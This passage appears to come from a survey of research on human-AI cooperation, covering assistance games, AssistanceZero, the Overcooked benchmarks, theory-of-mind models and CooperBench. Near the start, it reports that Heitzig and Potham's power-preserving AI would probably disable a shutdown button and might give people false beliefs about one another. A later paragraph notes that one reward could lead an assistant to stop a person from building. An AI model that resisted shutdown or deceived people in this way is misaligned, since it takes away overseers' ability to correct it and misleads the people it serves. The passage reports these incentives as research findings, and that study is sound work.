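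Unlike a player in an assistance game, this AI forms no belief about which goal Ana has, so in the block game it would have no reason to favour the tall shape just because most people want it. If it could pass, it would presumably let Ana place the last block, which avoids building the wrong shape but gives her less help. The proposal also has the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. The AI needn't infer Ana's reward function, but it has to know how she would act under each possible goal. That is her planner, which they showed can't be identified from behaviour. If the AI thought that people act against their goals, it would misjudge her power too.

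Heitzig and Potham point out some troubling incentives in their own approach. Their AI would usually let people pause it, but would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because people would lose its help for good if they pressed the button. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach their goals. These conclusions come from proofs about very simple situations and from informal argument. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

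They also suggest combining it with assistance games. The AI could start by treating every goal as equally important and gradually give more weight to the ones Ana seems to have. The speed of these updates would determine whether it behaved more like an assistant or more like a guardian of her options. Alternatively, it could play an assistance game with her but reject any action it expected to reduce people's power in the long run.

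## Does the model that predicts people best also train the best partner?

The games in the previous section were small enough for researchers to write the human model by hand. For a larger task, an AI needs a simulated person to practise with, and its designers have to choose a model of how that person behaves. Steiner argued against choosing a model by its predictive power alone. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared eight simulated people in a building game. The one that best predicted what real people did built much more slowly than they did, and slightly less accurate ones trained better assistants.

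### A house only one player can see

The game is a simplified version of Minecraft, in which players build with blocks. Suppose Ana and an assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, and only Ana sees the blueprint of the house they are building. Both earn a point whenever either correctly places or removes a block, and both lose one whenever either makes a mistake. This is an assistance game in which the hidden goal is the house. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this one has about 10⁴⁰⁰. The assistant can still infer a lot from a few blocks, because houses tend to have straight walls and a roof.

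Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that improves a policy by trial and error. The assistant learned to build almost nothing, because wrong blocks lose points. If it is 30% sure that a block is right, placing it earns 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4 points on average, and early in training its guesses are often worse than that. The researchers then rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and gave it some direct training in where to put them, which raised its share of the house from zero to 7%. But they warn that this reward may give the assistant a reason to stop the person from building, like the robot in the previous section that raced Ana to the last block.

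Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the house from deciding what to do. A neural network takes in the game so far and produces four outputs, called heads:

- The policy head suggests which actions are worth considering.
- The value head estimates how many points the players will earn from now on.
- The goal head gives the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house.
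- The human action head gives the probability of each action Ana might take next.

The assistant uses these heads to search ahead, as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go. AlphaZero can compute the position each move leads to and whether someone has won, but the assistant has to predict what Ana will do and which blocks are correct. In each imagined step, it tries an action, draws Ana's action from the human action head, and scores the result with the goal head. If the goal head gives a 70% probability that a spot needs wood, placing wood there scores 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. During training, the policy head learns to imitate the search's choices, the human action head learns from the partner's actual moves, and the goal head learns from the actual house.

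With a simulated partner, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the partner placed or broke from 200 to 158. After training, it did just as well without search, using only the policy head. Explicit predictions of the partner's next action therefore helped the assistant learn to help, but it didn't need them once it was trained.

### Eight simulated builders

The assistant trains only with a simulated partner, so it matters how that partner behaves. Two of the eight simulated builders learned from reward alone, one with AlphaZero and one with PPO. The PPO training included a bonus for randomness, which made that builder roughly Boltzmann-rational. Three others learned to imitate people from 18 recorded games in which five people built houses. The players built alone in half of the games and had help from an experienced Minecraft player in the other half. One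 imitator learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from both.

The last three builders add search to the imitators, a combination called piKL. At each imagined step, the search tries the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi_{\text{im}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the action's average score so far, and $\pi_{\text{im}}$ is the probability that the imitator gives the action. $N(s)$ is the number of tries so far in this situation, and $N(s,a)$ is how many of them used this action. After the search, the builder favours the actions tried most. The larger $c$ is, the closer the builder stays to the imitator and the less the scores affect its choice.

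Suppose the imitator gives a probability of 0.9 to walking on and 0.1 to placing a correct block, and the search scores these actions 0 and 1 respectively. In 100 tries, the search chooses the correct block about 13 times if $c$ is 30 and about 32 times if $c$ is 10.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how well each builder predicts people by its cross-entropy:

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)$$

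Here $a_t$ is the action a real person took at step $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model had given it. A lower cross-entropy is better. If a model gave Ana's two actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, its cross-entropy is (0.69 + 2.30)/2, or 1.50. If it gave them 0.9 and 0.001, its cross-entropy is 3.51, because the measure heavily penalises confident mistakes.

The researchers also let each builder work alone on 1,000 houses, to compare its pace with that of real people.

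| Builder | Cross-entropy on solo players | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitator, solo games | 2.11 | 30% |
| Imitator, assisted games | 2.13 | 40% |
| Imitator, all games | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 66% |
| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 74% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

A cross-entropy of 1.89 means that the best imitator typically gave people's actions a probability of about 0.15. The figure is about 0.14 for piKL with the same data and about one in 200,000 for the PPO builder, which is worse than uniform guessing over the game's roughly 20,000 actions. A house can be built in many different orders, and the PPO builder had presumably become very confident about a few of them.

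The best imitator predicts people's individual actions well, but finishes only about half as much of a house as they do. Cross-entropy doesn't capture this gap because it is measured only in situations that real people reached. When the imitator builds alone, it has to continue from its own mistakes. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of taking it outside the situations in its data. The probability that it is still within them after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Once outside, it has little data on what a person would do, so it is likely to make more mistakes, whereas a person would check the blueprint and fix the error.

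More accurate imitators weren't always better builders either. When the researchers removed the imitator's record of its own previous action, its predictions got worse (cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.40), but it finished slightly more of the house in ten minutes, 44% instead of 41%.

piKL corrects some of these errors because its search knows the goal. A shift from 10% to 13% in the probability of a correct block hardly affects the cross-entropy, but over hundreds of steps it can make a large difference to the house. The close match to human speed was partly a matter of tuning, however. With $c$ at 50, piKL predicted people almost as well as the imitator (1.91) but finished only 65% of the house in ten minutes. With $c$ at 10, it finished 82% but had a cross-entropy of 2.28, and it was much faster than people in the first few minutes. Laidlaw and colleagues chose 30 as a compromise.

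### Which builder trained the best assistant?

The researchers trained one assistant with each builder, then tested every assistant with every builder. They judged the pairs by how much of the house they finished and how few blocks the builder had to place or break. The piKL builders trained the best assistants overall, and the two reward-trained builders trained the worst. An assistant that has only practised with an expert may treat every block as a reliable clue to the house, even one that a real person has misplaced. The imitators are clumsier than people, so an assistant that practises with them may learn to infer too little from what its partner builds.

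This ranking comes entirely from simulations, and three of the eight builders in the tests were piKL models, which may have favoured assistants that had practised with piKL. Laidlaw and colleagues then tested only one assistant with real people, the one trained with piKL on all the games. No real person played with an assistant that had practised with a pure imitator, so the imitator might have trained an equally good one.

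Imitation can also be used to build the assistant itself. One such assistant learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, and acted when it was confident, much as a code-completion tool does. Another had extra training on the moves of the experienced player who had helped in the recorded games. Working with a piKL builder, they contributed 2% and 3% of the house, compared with 26% for AssistanceZero. This is partly because a good helper often does something different from what the person is about to do. When a player outlined a foundation, the AssistanceZero assistant dug it out. It could also finish part of a roof while the player worked elsewhere on the house.

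In the study with real players, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitator that had the extra training, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with a human expert, in varying orders. They rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the player broke a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

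This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful helper on a fairly large task, but weaker evidence about human models. All the human data behind the simulated builder came from five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. The imitating assistant was trained on only nine games of expert help, so more data might have narrowed the gap. The players also had an exact blueprint of what they wanted, so the study avoids Armstrong's objection that people don't know their own reward function.

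### Copying people or responding to them

An assistant that practises with a simulated person learns a best response to that simulation, which can exploit errors in the model. *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information* (Ficici and Pfeffer, 2008) shows how this can happen in an experiment with a bargaining game. Three players try to reach a goal square on a coloured board, and each move uses up a chip of the right colour. Two of them, the proposers, each offer to swap chips with the third, who can accept one offer or neither. The proposers don't know each other's chips.

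Ficici and Pfeffer used games among 69 people to fit three models of how proposers choose. In the simplest, a proposer considers only what each side would gain from an offer. In the second, she also considers whether the third player will accept, and in the last, she considers what her rival might offer as well. On new games, the average penalty for a wrong prediction, calculated like cross-entropy, fell from 3.00 with the simplest model to 2.84 with the second and 2.75 with the last.

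They then built two computer players from each model. One copied people by making the offer that was most likely under the model. The other used the model to predict its human rival and made the offer with the highest expected gain for itself. These are the computer players' total gains over 45 starting positions, in games with 59 new people.

| What proposers consider, according to the model | Copying people | Best response |
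|---|---|---|
| Gains only | 574 | 1,427 |
| Gains and the third player | 1,325 | 1,575 |
| Gains, the third player and the rival | 1,739 | 1,531 |

People in the same role gained 1,693. Better prediction made the copiers play better. It helped the best responders only at first, and they did slightly worse with the most accurate model than with the second most accurate. Copying people earned more than best response with the most accurate model, but less with either of the others.

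Ficici and Pfeffer trace the best responders' disappointing results to their model of the third player, which overestimated how often people would accept greedy offers. Suppose a fair offer would gain the proposer 40 points and people accept it 80% of the time, so it is worth 32 points on average. A greedy offer would gain 100 points, but people accept it only 15% of the time, so it is worth 15. If the model predicts that people will accept the greedy offer 35% of the time, that offer seems to be worth 35, and the best responder makes it. The model could cause this mistake even if it were right about every offer that people normally make, because a best responder picks the option the model rates highest, and an option may be rated highest because the model is wrong about it. The best copier used the same model of the third player, but it had learned from people not to make such offers.

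The comparison isn't entirely fair to best response, because the best responders cared only about their own gains, while the copiers had learned people's concern for others. The third player gained 1,870 points from the best copier's offers and at most 572 from a best responder's. In an assistance game, the AI shares the person's reward, so it has no reason to be greedy. But it can still choose an action that looks good only because its model of the person is wrong.

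### Advice that people don't follow

One such mistake is to assume that a person will follow the AI's suggestions. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives an example in which perfect advice leaves the user worse off than no advice. In chess terms, Ana can play safe, which earns 0.5 points, or sacrifice a piece. After the sacrifice, the right move earns 1 point and the wrong one loses 1. Without advice, she plays safe.

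The best line is to sacrifice and then find the right move, so an AI that knows the game perfectly will recommend both steps. Suppose Ana accepts each suggestion with probability $\alpha$. If she rejects the first, she plays safe. If she sacrifices but rejects the second, she picks a move at random, which is worth 0 on average. Her expected score is

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2} + \alpha^2$$

She gets 0.74 if $\alpha$ is 0.8, which is better than playing alone, but 0.44 if $\alpha$ is 0.3, which is worse. The advice helps only if she accepts it more than half the time, because otherwise the AI is likely to talk her into a sharp position and then fail to get her out.

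Dieckow and Murena's remedy is for the AI to plan as if each suggestion took effect only with probability $\alpha$ and Ana otherwise did what she would have done anyway. They prove that a user given the best suggestions for this modified problem never does worse on average than she would alone. In the example, the AI would recommend the sacrifice only if $\alpha$ was above one half.

The proof requires the AI to know $\alpha$ and how Ana plays when she ignores its suggestions. If it doesn't, it can estimate both with Bayes' rule from the suggestions she takes and what she does when she rejects one. In a simulated grid world where users accepted at most 30% of suggestions, an assistant that did this scored far better than one that always suggested the best move. Performance suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often users would listen. The simulated users' willingness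 to accept advice didn't depend on whether earlier advice had turned out well, whereas a real person's surely would.

### Practising without people

Much of the research on training partners uses a version of the video game Overcooked that Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and others introduced for this purpose in 2019. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they carry ingredients to the pots, put the soup in dishes and deliver it for shared points. An agent can become very good at this through self-play, which means practising with a copy of itself. But the two copies develop habits that suit only each other. If they always go round the counter clockwise, a person who goes the other way will keep bumping into the agent. Carroll and colleagues found that an agent that had practised with a model imitating human players did better with people than one trained by self-play.

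Later researchers tried to get the same benefit without human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with a population of self-play partners. Each partner started training from a different random point and so developed different habits, and copies saved early in training stood in for less skilled players. An agent that has to work with all of them can't depend on any one habit. None of these partners is meant to predict what a person will do, yet for a few years agents trained with them did better in published results than agents trained with imitators of people.

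*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches with real players and found the opposite, that human data worked very well, especially in a more complicated kitchen. The researchers also thought that a single imitator captures only some of the ways people play. They instead used a model that learns a hidden code for each player's style and skill, then varies the code to produce new partners. Practising with these partners improved the results whether the model had learned from people or from simulated agents.

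In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), a group that included several of the same researchers, reported a result that favoured simulated partners. They took a partner-generating model that had learned only from simulated agents and added an adversary, which searches for the partners that the learning agent handles worst, as measured by regret. Regret is the score a partner gets with a copy of itself minus its score with the learner. If a partner scores 100 with its copy and 40 with the learner, the regret is 60, and the learner has something to gain from practising with it. An adversary that just minimised the score would choose partners who stand in a corner and do nothing, but these partners score 0 with anyone, so their regret is 0.

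Forty people played with the resulting agent and five others in two kitchens. In both kitchens, the new agent outscored one that had practised with an imitator of people, and in the harder kitchen it scored 38% higher than the previous best method. Some of the reported p-values are far too small for 40 players (one is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰), so the tests probably counted many measurements from each player as independent. The comparison also gives little evidence about the value of human data in general, because the agent that practised with an imitator used the plain one from 2019. Chaudhary and colleagues didn't test Liang's partner-generating model with human data, which would have been harder to beat.

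Varying the kitchen in training can help as much as varying the partner. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained a single self-play agent across a very wide range of kitchens, and it scored higher with people than agents that had practised with a population of partners. Habits that depend on one layout are presumably useless when the layout keeps changing. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the kitchen and the partner. In a study with 73 people, their agent outscored five others, including Jha's, in two kitchens that were not in its training, and people rated it the most adaptable. All the agents in this study learned without human data, so the study doesn't show how an agent trained on human data would have done.

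Zhang and colleagues also trained their agent to predict the next state of the kitchen, which requires anticipating its partner. Without this task, the agent did worse with unfamiliar AI partners. With it, the agent's internal states came to reflect how skilled its partner was, and it predicted people's movements better than chance although it had never trained on human play. It also adapted to its partner's skill. With a skilled partner, it put an onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to add the next one, but with a beginner it preferred to fill the other pot so that at least one soup would start cooking. Accurate prediction therefore seems to help an agent cooperate, provided that it predicts the partner it actually has. However, the agent learned to recognise broad levels of skill rather than what a particular player intended.

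Skilled practice partners aren't always the most useful. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), agents that practised with a variety of flawed partners coordinated well with 40 real players. All these results come from one small game. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues argue that the game's original version is inadequate for testing how agents coordinate with strangers. Their replacement hides part of the kitchen from each cook and changes the recipe, so the players have more to work out about each other.

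### People adapt to their partners

Even a perfect record of how people behave may be out of date once they start working with an AI. In the Overcooked experiment in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people who played with an AI gradually took over more of the soup deliveries, though the pair's total score stayed about the same. A model fitted to their first few games would have underestimated their share of later deliveries.

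The change can be much larger when the game gives people a reason to mistrust each other. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports an experiment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Players could talk to their partner before every round. With a human partner, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move, which 40% of people used with a person and nobody used with an AI. With an AI partner, the most common strategy was to cooperate whatever happened, which 40% chose with the AI but only 15% with a person. An AI trained on games between people would therefore wrongly predict that people would retaliate against it.

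Laidlaw and colleagues' recorded games contain a milder version of this effect. On games where the player had help, the imitator trained on solo games had a cross-entropy of 2.15, compared with 2.06 for the one trained on assisted games. The difference is small, but the helper in those games was an experienced human, and people may treat an AI differently. They may also learn its habits, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected of experienced users. Once Ana has seen the assistant clear a whole row after she broke one block, she may start breaking one block as a signal and leaving the rest. An imitator trained on people who build alone would predict that she will break them all herself.

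## What does theory of mind add to cooperation?

A builder who breaks one block and leaves the rest of the row to the assistant expects it to infer that she wants those blocks broken too. This takes theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to reason from them. Most of the human models described so far include a person's goals and limits, but assume that she knows where things are and has no beliefs about what the AI is doing. A helper may need to model her beliefs about both.

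Children develop theory of mind at around three or four, and psychologists disagree about how it works. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) describes several accounts. In one, children build something like a scientific theory of minds and test it against what people do. In another, they simulate other people with their own minds, asking how they would behave if they had the other person's beliefs and desires. The second account resembles Armstrong's empathy machine. Simulation would be risky for an AI because its own reasoning may be nothing like ours.

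### Strawberries on the balcony

AI researchers mostly use Bayesian theory of mind, which Baker (2012) set out in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* as an account of how people understand each other. It uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's beliefs and desires together from what she does:

$$P(b, g \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b, g)\, P(b)\, P(g)$$

Here $a$ is the person's action, $g$ her goal and $b$ her beliefs about the world. $P(b)$ depends on what she has had the chance to see. Rane and colleagues' coffee drinker, who didn't realise that a building was unlocked, was wrong about which moves were possible. People are also often wrong about where things are.

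Suppose Ana's flatmate moves her strawberries from the fridge to a cool box on the balcony, and a household robot sees this. Later Ana walks to the fridge, which now contains milk but no strawberries. Before she set off, the robot thought she was 70% likely to want strawberries and 30% likely to want milk. It assumes that 90% of the time people go where they believe the thing they want is, and 10% of the time they go to the other place.

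If the robot infers only goals, it assumes that Ana knows where everything is. After she walks to the fridge, strawberries have a weight of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and milk has a weight of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The probability that she wants strawberries falls to 0.21, and the robot goes to the fridge to get her milk.

If the robot also infers beliefs, it gives a probability of 0.8 that Ana doesn't know about the move, because she was probably out at the time. Wanting strawberries without knowing about the move now has a weight of 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504. Wanting them and knowing has a weight of 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.014, and wanting milk still has a weight of 0.27. The probability that she wants strawberries is therefore 0.518/0.788, or 0.66, so the robot should go to the balcony or tell her where they are.

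If Ana had been in the kitchen during the move, the robot might put the chance that she missed it at only 0.05. Given the same walk, the probability of strawberries would then be 0.27, and milk would be the better guess.

In 2018 Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict what simulated agents in small grid worlds would do from their past behaviour, without building in how beliefs and goals lead to actions. This needs fewer assumptions about minds, but correctly predicting that Ana will go to the fridge isn't enough for a helper to decide whether to get the milk or mention the balcony. Cuzzolin argues that a theory of mind should explain behaviour as well as predict it, and that it should be most useful in rare situations, where there is little past behaviour to learn from. How it could do this is an open question, as Cuzzolin admits, because a machine would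 presumably have to learn its theory of mind from past behaviour too.

### Heading for the hydrant

Ana also has beliefs about the robot. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person and an AI who have to put out a fire. They need both a hydrant and a fire extinguisher, so each has to get a different one. They can see each other move but can't talk.

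Suppose Ana is 3 steps from the hydrant and 5 from the extinguisher, while the robot is 4 steps from the hydrant and 9 from the extinguisher. If the robot expects Ana to take the nearer tool whatever it does, its best response is to fetch the extinguisher, and they need 9 steps to collect both. If it expects her to watch where it is going, it can head for the hydrant. Ana sees this and turns toward the extinguisher, so they need only 5 steps, or slightly more if she had already started toward the hydrant.

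To plan like this, the robot needs a model of what Ana will infer from its movements. Yu and colleagues assume that she interprets the robot as if it were a person who ignores his partner, which is one step of the level-k reasoning described earlier. She uses Bayes' rule to work out from its moves how likely each possible goal is. To find out how such a person moves, the researchers recorded 190 people steering through grids toward assigned goals. A neural network trained on most of these people predicted 79% of the others' moves, compared with 45% for a model that assumes everyone takes the shortest path.

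In a second experiment, 300 people watched sequences of four to eight moves and guessed which of two goals each player had. They were right only 55 to 60% of the time when the AI had not been trained to make its goal clear. Yu and colleagues then gave some AIs a bonus during training whenever the belief model would have inferred the right goal, and people found these AIs' goals much easier to guess. The bonus worked best when the belief model modelled the AI as moving like a real person instead of perfectly.

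The main experiment tested whether the belief model helps a team. Each player could reach either a star or a triangle, and they scored only if both reached the same shape. The researchers assigned each of 400 people to one of five AIs for 30 games. The AI trained with the belief model scored significantly higher with people than the other four, which included one trained with a model of people who ignore their partner and two trained with varied populations of partners. In one layout, it began by moving up toward the star, and 10 of 12 people went to the star too. An AI trained by self-play moved down, which was consistent with either goal, and only 5 of 13 people ended up at the same shape as the AI.

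The belief-trained AI expects people to watch it and infer its goal, which is a disadvantage when they don't. With simulated people who ignored it, it scored 0.58, compared with 0.63 for the AI that expected to be ignored. With simulated people who did infer its goal, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the other AI. Real people evidently watched the AI enough for belief training to help.

The belief model also helped to predict people's moves. In the main experiment, nobody told participants which shape to aim for, and a model that assigned them a random goal predicted 61% of their moves. Accuracy rose to 73% when the model used the goal they would have inferred from the AI's moves. But the belief model was poor at predicting what any one person believed. In a simpler grid with two goals, its predictions of the AI's goal matched people's guesses only 58% of the time. The AI probably didn't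 need better predictions, since it doesn't have to predict what someone will conclude from an ambiguous move if it can avoid making one.

### A medic and a firefighter

If the person can't see the AI, the AI has to do all the adapting. *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez, 2025) studies this with a game in which a medic and a firefighter enter a burning building. Each chooses one of two rooms, knowing only each room's size, distance and fire intensity.

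The firefighter can rescue up to 40 people, minus the fire's intensity and a twentieth of the distance. The medic can rescue up to 70, minus five times the intensity and a tenth of the distance. If they choose the same room, the firefighter holds back the fire, so the medic's limit falls by only one person per unit of intensity. Suppose both rooms have an intensity of 8 and a distance of 100. In separate rooms, the medic can rescue 20 people and the firefighter 27, for a total of 47. Together they can rescue 52 + 27, or 79, but only if the room contains that many. If each room contains 30 people, they rescue more by splitting up.

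The players have to learn these rules from experience. The AI does so by instance-based learning, a theory of how people decide from memory. It stores each choice with its result and judges a room by a weighted average of past results:

$$V = \sum_i P_i\, u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the result of a past choice, and its weight $P_i$ is larger if the choice was recent, frequent or similar to the current one. A level-1 agent learns only how its own choices turn out. A level-2 agent runs a level-1 agent inside itself to predict its partner's choice, then picks the room that goes best with that choice. This is a computational version of using one's own mind to simulate someone else's.

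In simulations, a level-1 agent and a level-2 agent worked best together, especially when they needed to split up. Two agents at the same level did badly on those trials, presumably because they reasoned alike and chose the same room.

The experiment with people didn't confirm this. Of 240 recruits, 194 passed the attention checks. They never saw their partner's choices, a restriction meant to make them behave like level-1 agents. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best), they averaged 0.65 with a level-1 partner and 0.64 with a level-2 partner. Scores were 0.54 with a random partner and 0.86 with an optimal one, so a better partner could have helped substantially.

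The likely reason is that the level-2 agent predicted people badly. Its internal model matched at most 65% of their choices between two rooms. When Seow and colleagues adjusted the model's memory and attention settings to each person, it matched 80% within about 15 trials. In further simulations, a level-2 agent with the adjusted settings did better when the players needed to split up. Those simulations strongly favoured the agent, because the researchers had fitted the settings to the same choices it then had to predict. They also used recordings of people, who couldn't react to their new partner.

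Reasoning one level deeper than Ana therefore doesn't help an AI that can't predict what she will do. Yu and colleagues' AI had an easier task because it could make itself predictable and let people do some of the adapting.

### Two sofas

Cooperation can fail even when both partners make reasonable predictions about each other. Suppose Ana and a robot want to carry one of two identical sofas, each of which needs two people. Ana steps toward the left sofa and the robot toward the right one. Each sees this, predicts that the other will carry on, and turns round, so they are heading for opposite sofas again. Each prediction turned out false because the other partner was also acting on a prediction.

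Models of shared agency avoid this by having each partner ask what "we" are doing. *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an "Imagined We"* describes one such model. Each partner imagines a single agent that controls both of their bodies, and uses Bayes' rule to infer that agent's intention from both partners' movements, including their own.

Suppose each step goes toward the sofa "we" intend with probability 0.8. After one step left and one step right, each sofa still has a probability of one half. If the next two steps, which are partly random, both go left, the probability of the left sofa rises to 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²), or 0.94. Ana and the robot have seen the same steps, so they reach the same figure and both keep going left. Neither had a reason to prefer that sofa, but a small coincidence has committed them both to it. No group mind exists, however, only their separate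 estimates of what "we" intend, and these can diverge if a wall hides some of the robot's steps from Ana.

The study tested this in a hunting game where several players had to settle on one of several comparable targets. People kept performing well as a team, and so did simulated hunters that reasoned about "we". Simulated hunters that had learned to share a reward through reinforcement learning did not. A shared reward makes it worthwhile to catch any of the targets together, but doesn't determine which one to chase.

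### Consistent and compatible

*Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) defines a good partner by the results it achieves, without requiring any particular way of thinking. In its setting, two players who both know the payoffs play the same game many times. A socially intelligent agent has to be consistent and compatible.

Consistency means learning to respond well to whatever the partner does. In one version, the agent's average regret over $T$ rounds has to be small, with high probability, against every possible partner:

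$$\frac{1}{T} \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, G(a, a'_t) - G(a_t, a'_t) \,\big] \le \epsilon$$

$G$ is the agent's payoff, and $a_t$ and $a'_t$ are the actions that the agent and its partner took in round $t$. The sum compares the agent's score with that of the best single action it could have repeated in every round.

One of Loftin and colleagues' examples shows why this isn't enough. Both players receive the number of points in the table.

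| | The robot picks A | The robot picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana picks A | 2 | 0 |
| Ana picks B | 0 | 1 |

If both players always pick B, they get 1 point a round. This is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player would gain by changing alone, so neither has any regret. But they get only half the points they could. Compatibility rules this out by requiring that when two members of a socially intelligent group play each other, they score about as well as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

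Loftin and colleagues prove that agents with both properties exist. Their agent starts by following a convention, such as "always pick A", and switches to ordinary learning if its regret grows too large. But it cooperates only with partners who share the convention. The researchers point out that another group could open every game with a secret sequence of moves and refuse to follow its convention with anyone who didn't know the sequence. A newcomer would have to get such partners to cooperate by relying only on the fact that they learn.

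A robot that can predict how its partner learns may be able to lead her to a better choice. Loftin and colleagues doubt that people minimise regret exactly, and think it more realistic that they respond to the average of what a partner has done so far. Suppose Ana does this, and that she and the robot score 2 points when both pick A, 1 when both pick B, and nothing when their choices differ. The robot has picked B for 11 rounds. If it now picks A every time, they score nothing for six rounds, because Ana still expects B. By then she has seen A in 6 of 17 rounds, so she expects an average of 2 × 6/17, or 0.71, points from picking A and 11/17, or 0.65, from picking B. She switches to A. The robot has given up 6 points and makes them back over the next six rounds.

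It needed only a simple model of how Ana learns, but it also had to wait for her to catch up and to know that A was better for her. Loftin and colleagues' players start with that knowledge, but it is usually the hardest thing for an AI to find out.

### Should a person and an AI be a "we"?

When the sofas were identical, it didn't matter whose steps settled the choice, but it matters a lot if Ana prefers the left one. Suppose she takes two steps left while the robot takes two steps right. A robot that reasons about "we" counts its own steps as evidence about their common goal, so they cancel out Ana's and it gives each sofa a probability of one half. A robot that looks only at Ana's steps gives the left sofa a probability of 0.94. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had their assistant ignore its own actions for much the same reason.

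So Ana's behaviour should determine their shared goal, and reasoning about "we" can help them choose how to reach it when she has no preference among several ways.

A team also depends on its members keeping their word, and people have reasons to do so that an AI lacks, such as the risk of losing friends. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), who edited the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2026*, point out that trust, reputation and the risk of ostracism shape how people reason about each other. They think it is unclear whether an AI could have the benefits of theory of mind without the conditions that produced it in humans. They suggest that human-like social intelligence perhaps shouldn't be the goal, partly because people might be less tempted to treat an AI without it as human.

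An AI that can't stick to a joint plan is a poor helper even when it knows exactly what Ana wants. If they are moving a sofa together, she has to trust that the AI will lift its end when she lifts hers. That requires a reliable commitment, which an AI might be able to make without human feelings about breaking it.

### Passing the test and using the answer

Language models have learned from an enormous amount of writing about what people think and want. Researchers often test the models' theory of mind with short stories. In one, somebody moves an object while its owner is away, and the model is asked where the owner will look. According to Cuzzolin, most of these researchers reached sceptical conclusions, and one found that trivial changes to the stories made models fail. Many of the models they tested are now far behind the best ones.

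Even a perfect score on questions like "Where will Ana look?" would not show that a model can use theory of mind to help someone, because the question makes it clear that Ana's belief matters. A helper has to notice this without a prompt, remember it while doing something else, and change its own plans accordingly.

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents do this with each other. Each of the 652 tasks gives two agents a different feature to add to the same program. The features are compatible but usually affect the same code. The agents work on separate copies and can't see each other's changes, though they can send messages at any time. They succeed if the combined program passes the tests for both features.

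The study, published in January 2026, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, MiniMax-M2 and two 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features alone. Agents used up to a fifth of their steps to send messages, which made their changes less likely to clash but didn't significantly raise the success rate. In one case the agents agreed which lines each would edit, but never discussed the values their code should use.

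Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures to find their causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other acted as if its partner weren't doing it. Another 32% came from promises that an agent broke or that its partner couldn't check, and 26% from poor communication, such as unanswered questions. In the largest group, the second agent had all the information it needed and could quite possibly have answered a question about its partner's plan, but it didn't use that information when it acted.

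In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same restrictions, compared with three out of ten for the agents, so splitting the work does not by itself explain the agents' low success rate.

Newer results look much better, at least when the agents work within some structure. In May 2026 the benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), reported that a single agent passed 56% of the tasks and two agents with a shared code history passed 51%. A team with a leader, a shared task list and a common notepad passed 61%.

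Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, had agents turn repeated problems into rules, which software then enforced. One rule requires a second agent to review any change to a part of the program that others rely on. On 47 of the tasks, a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent solved 26, an ordinary pair solved 13, and a pair using Relic solved 28. Relic's lead over the single agent is too small to mean much, but its improvement over the ordinary pair is substantial.

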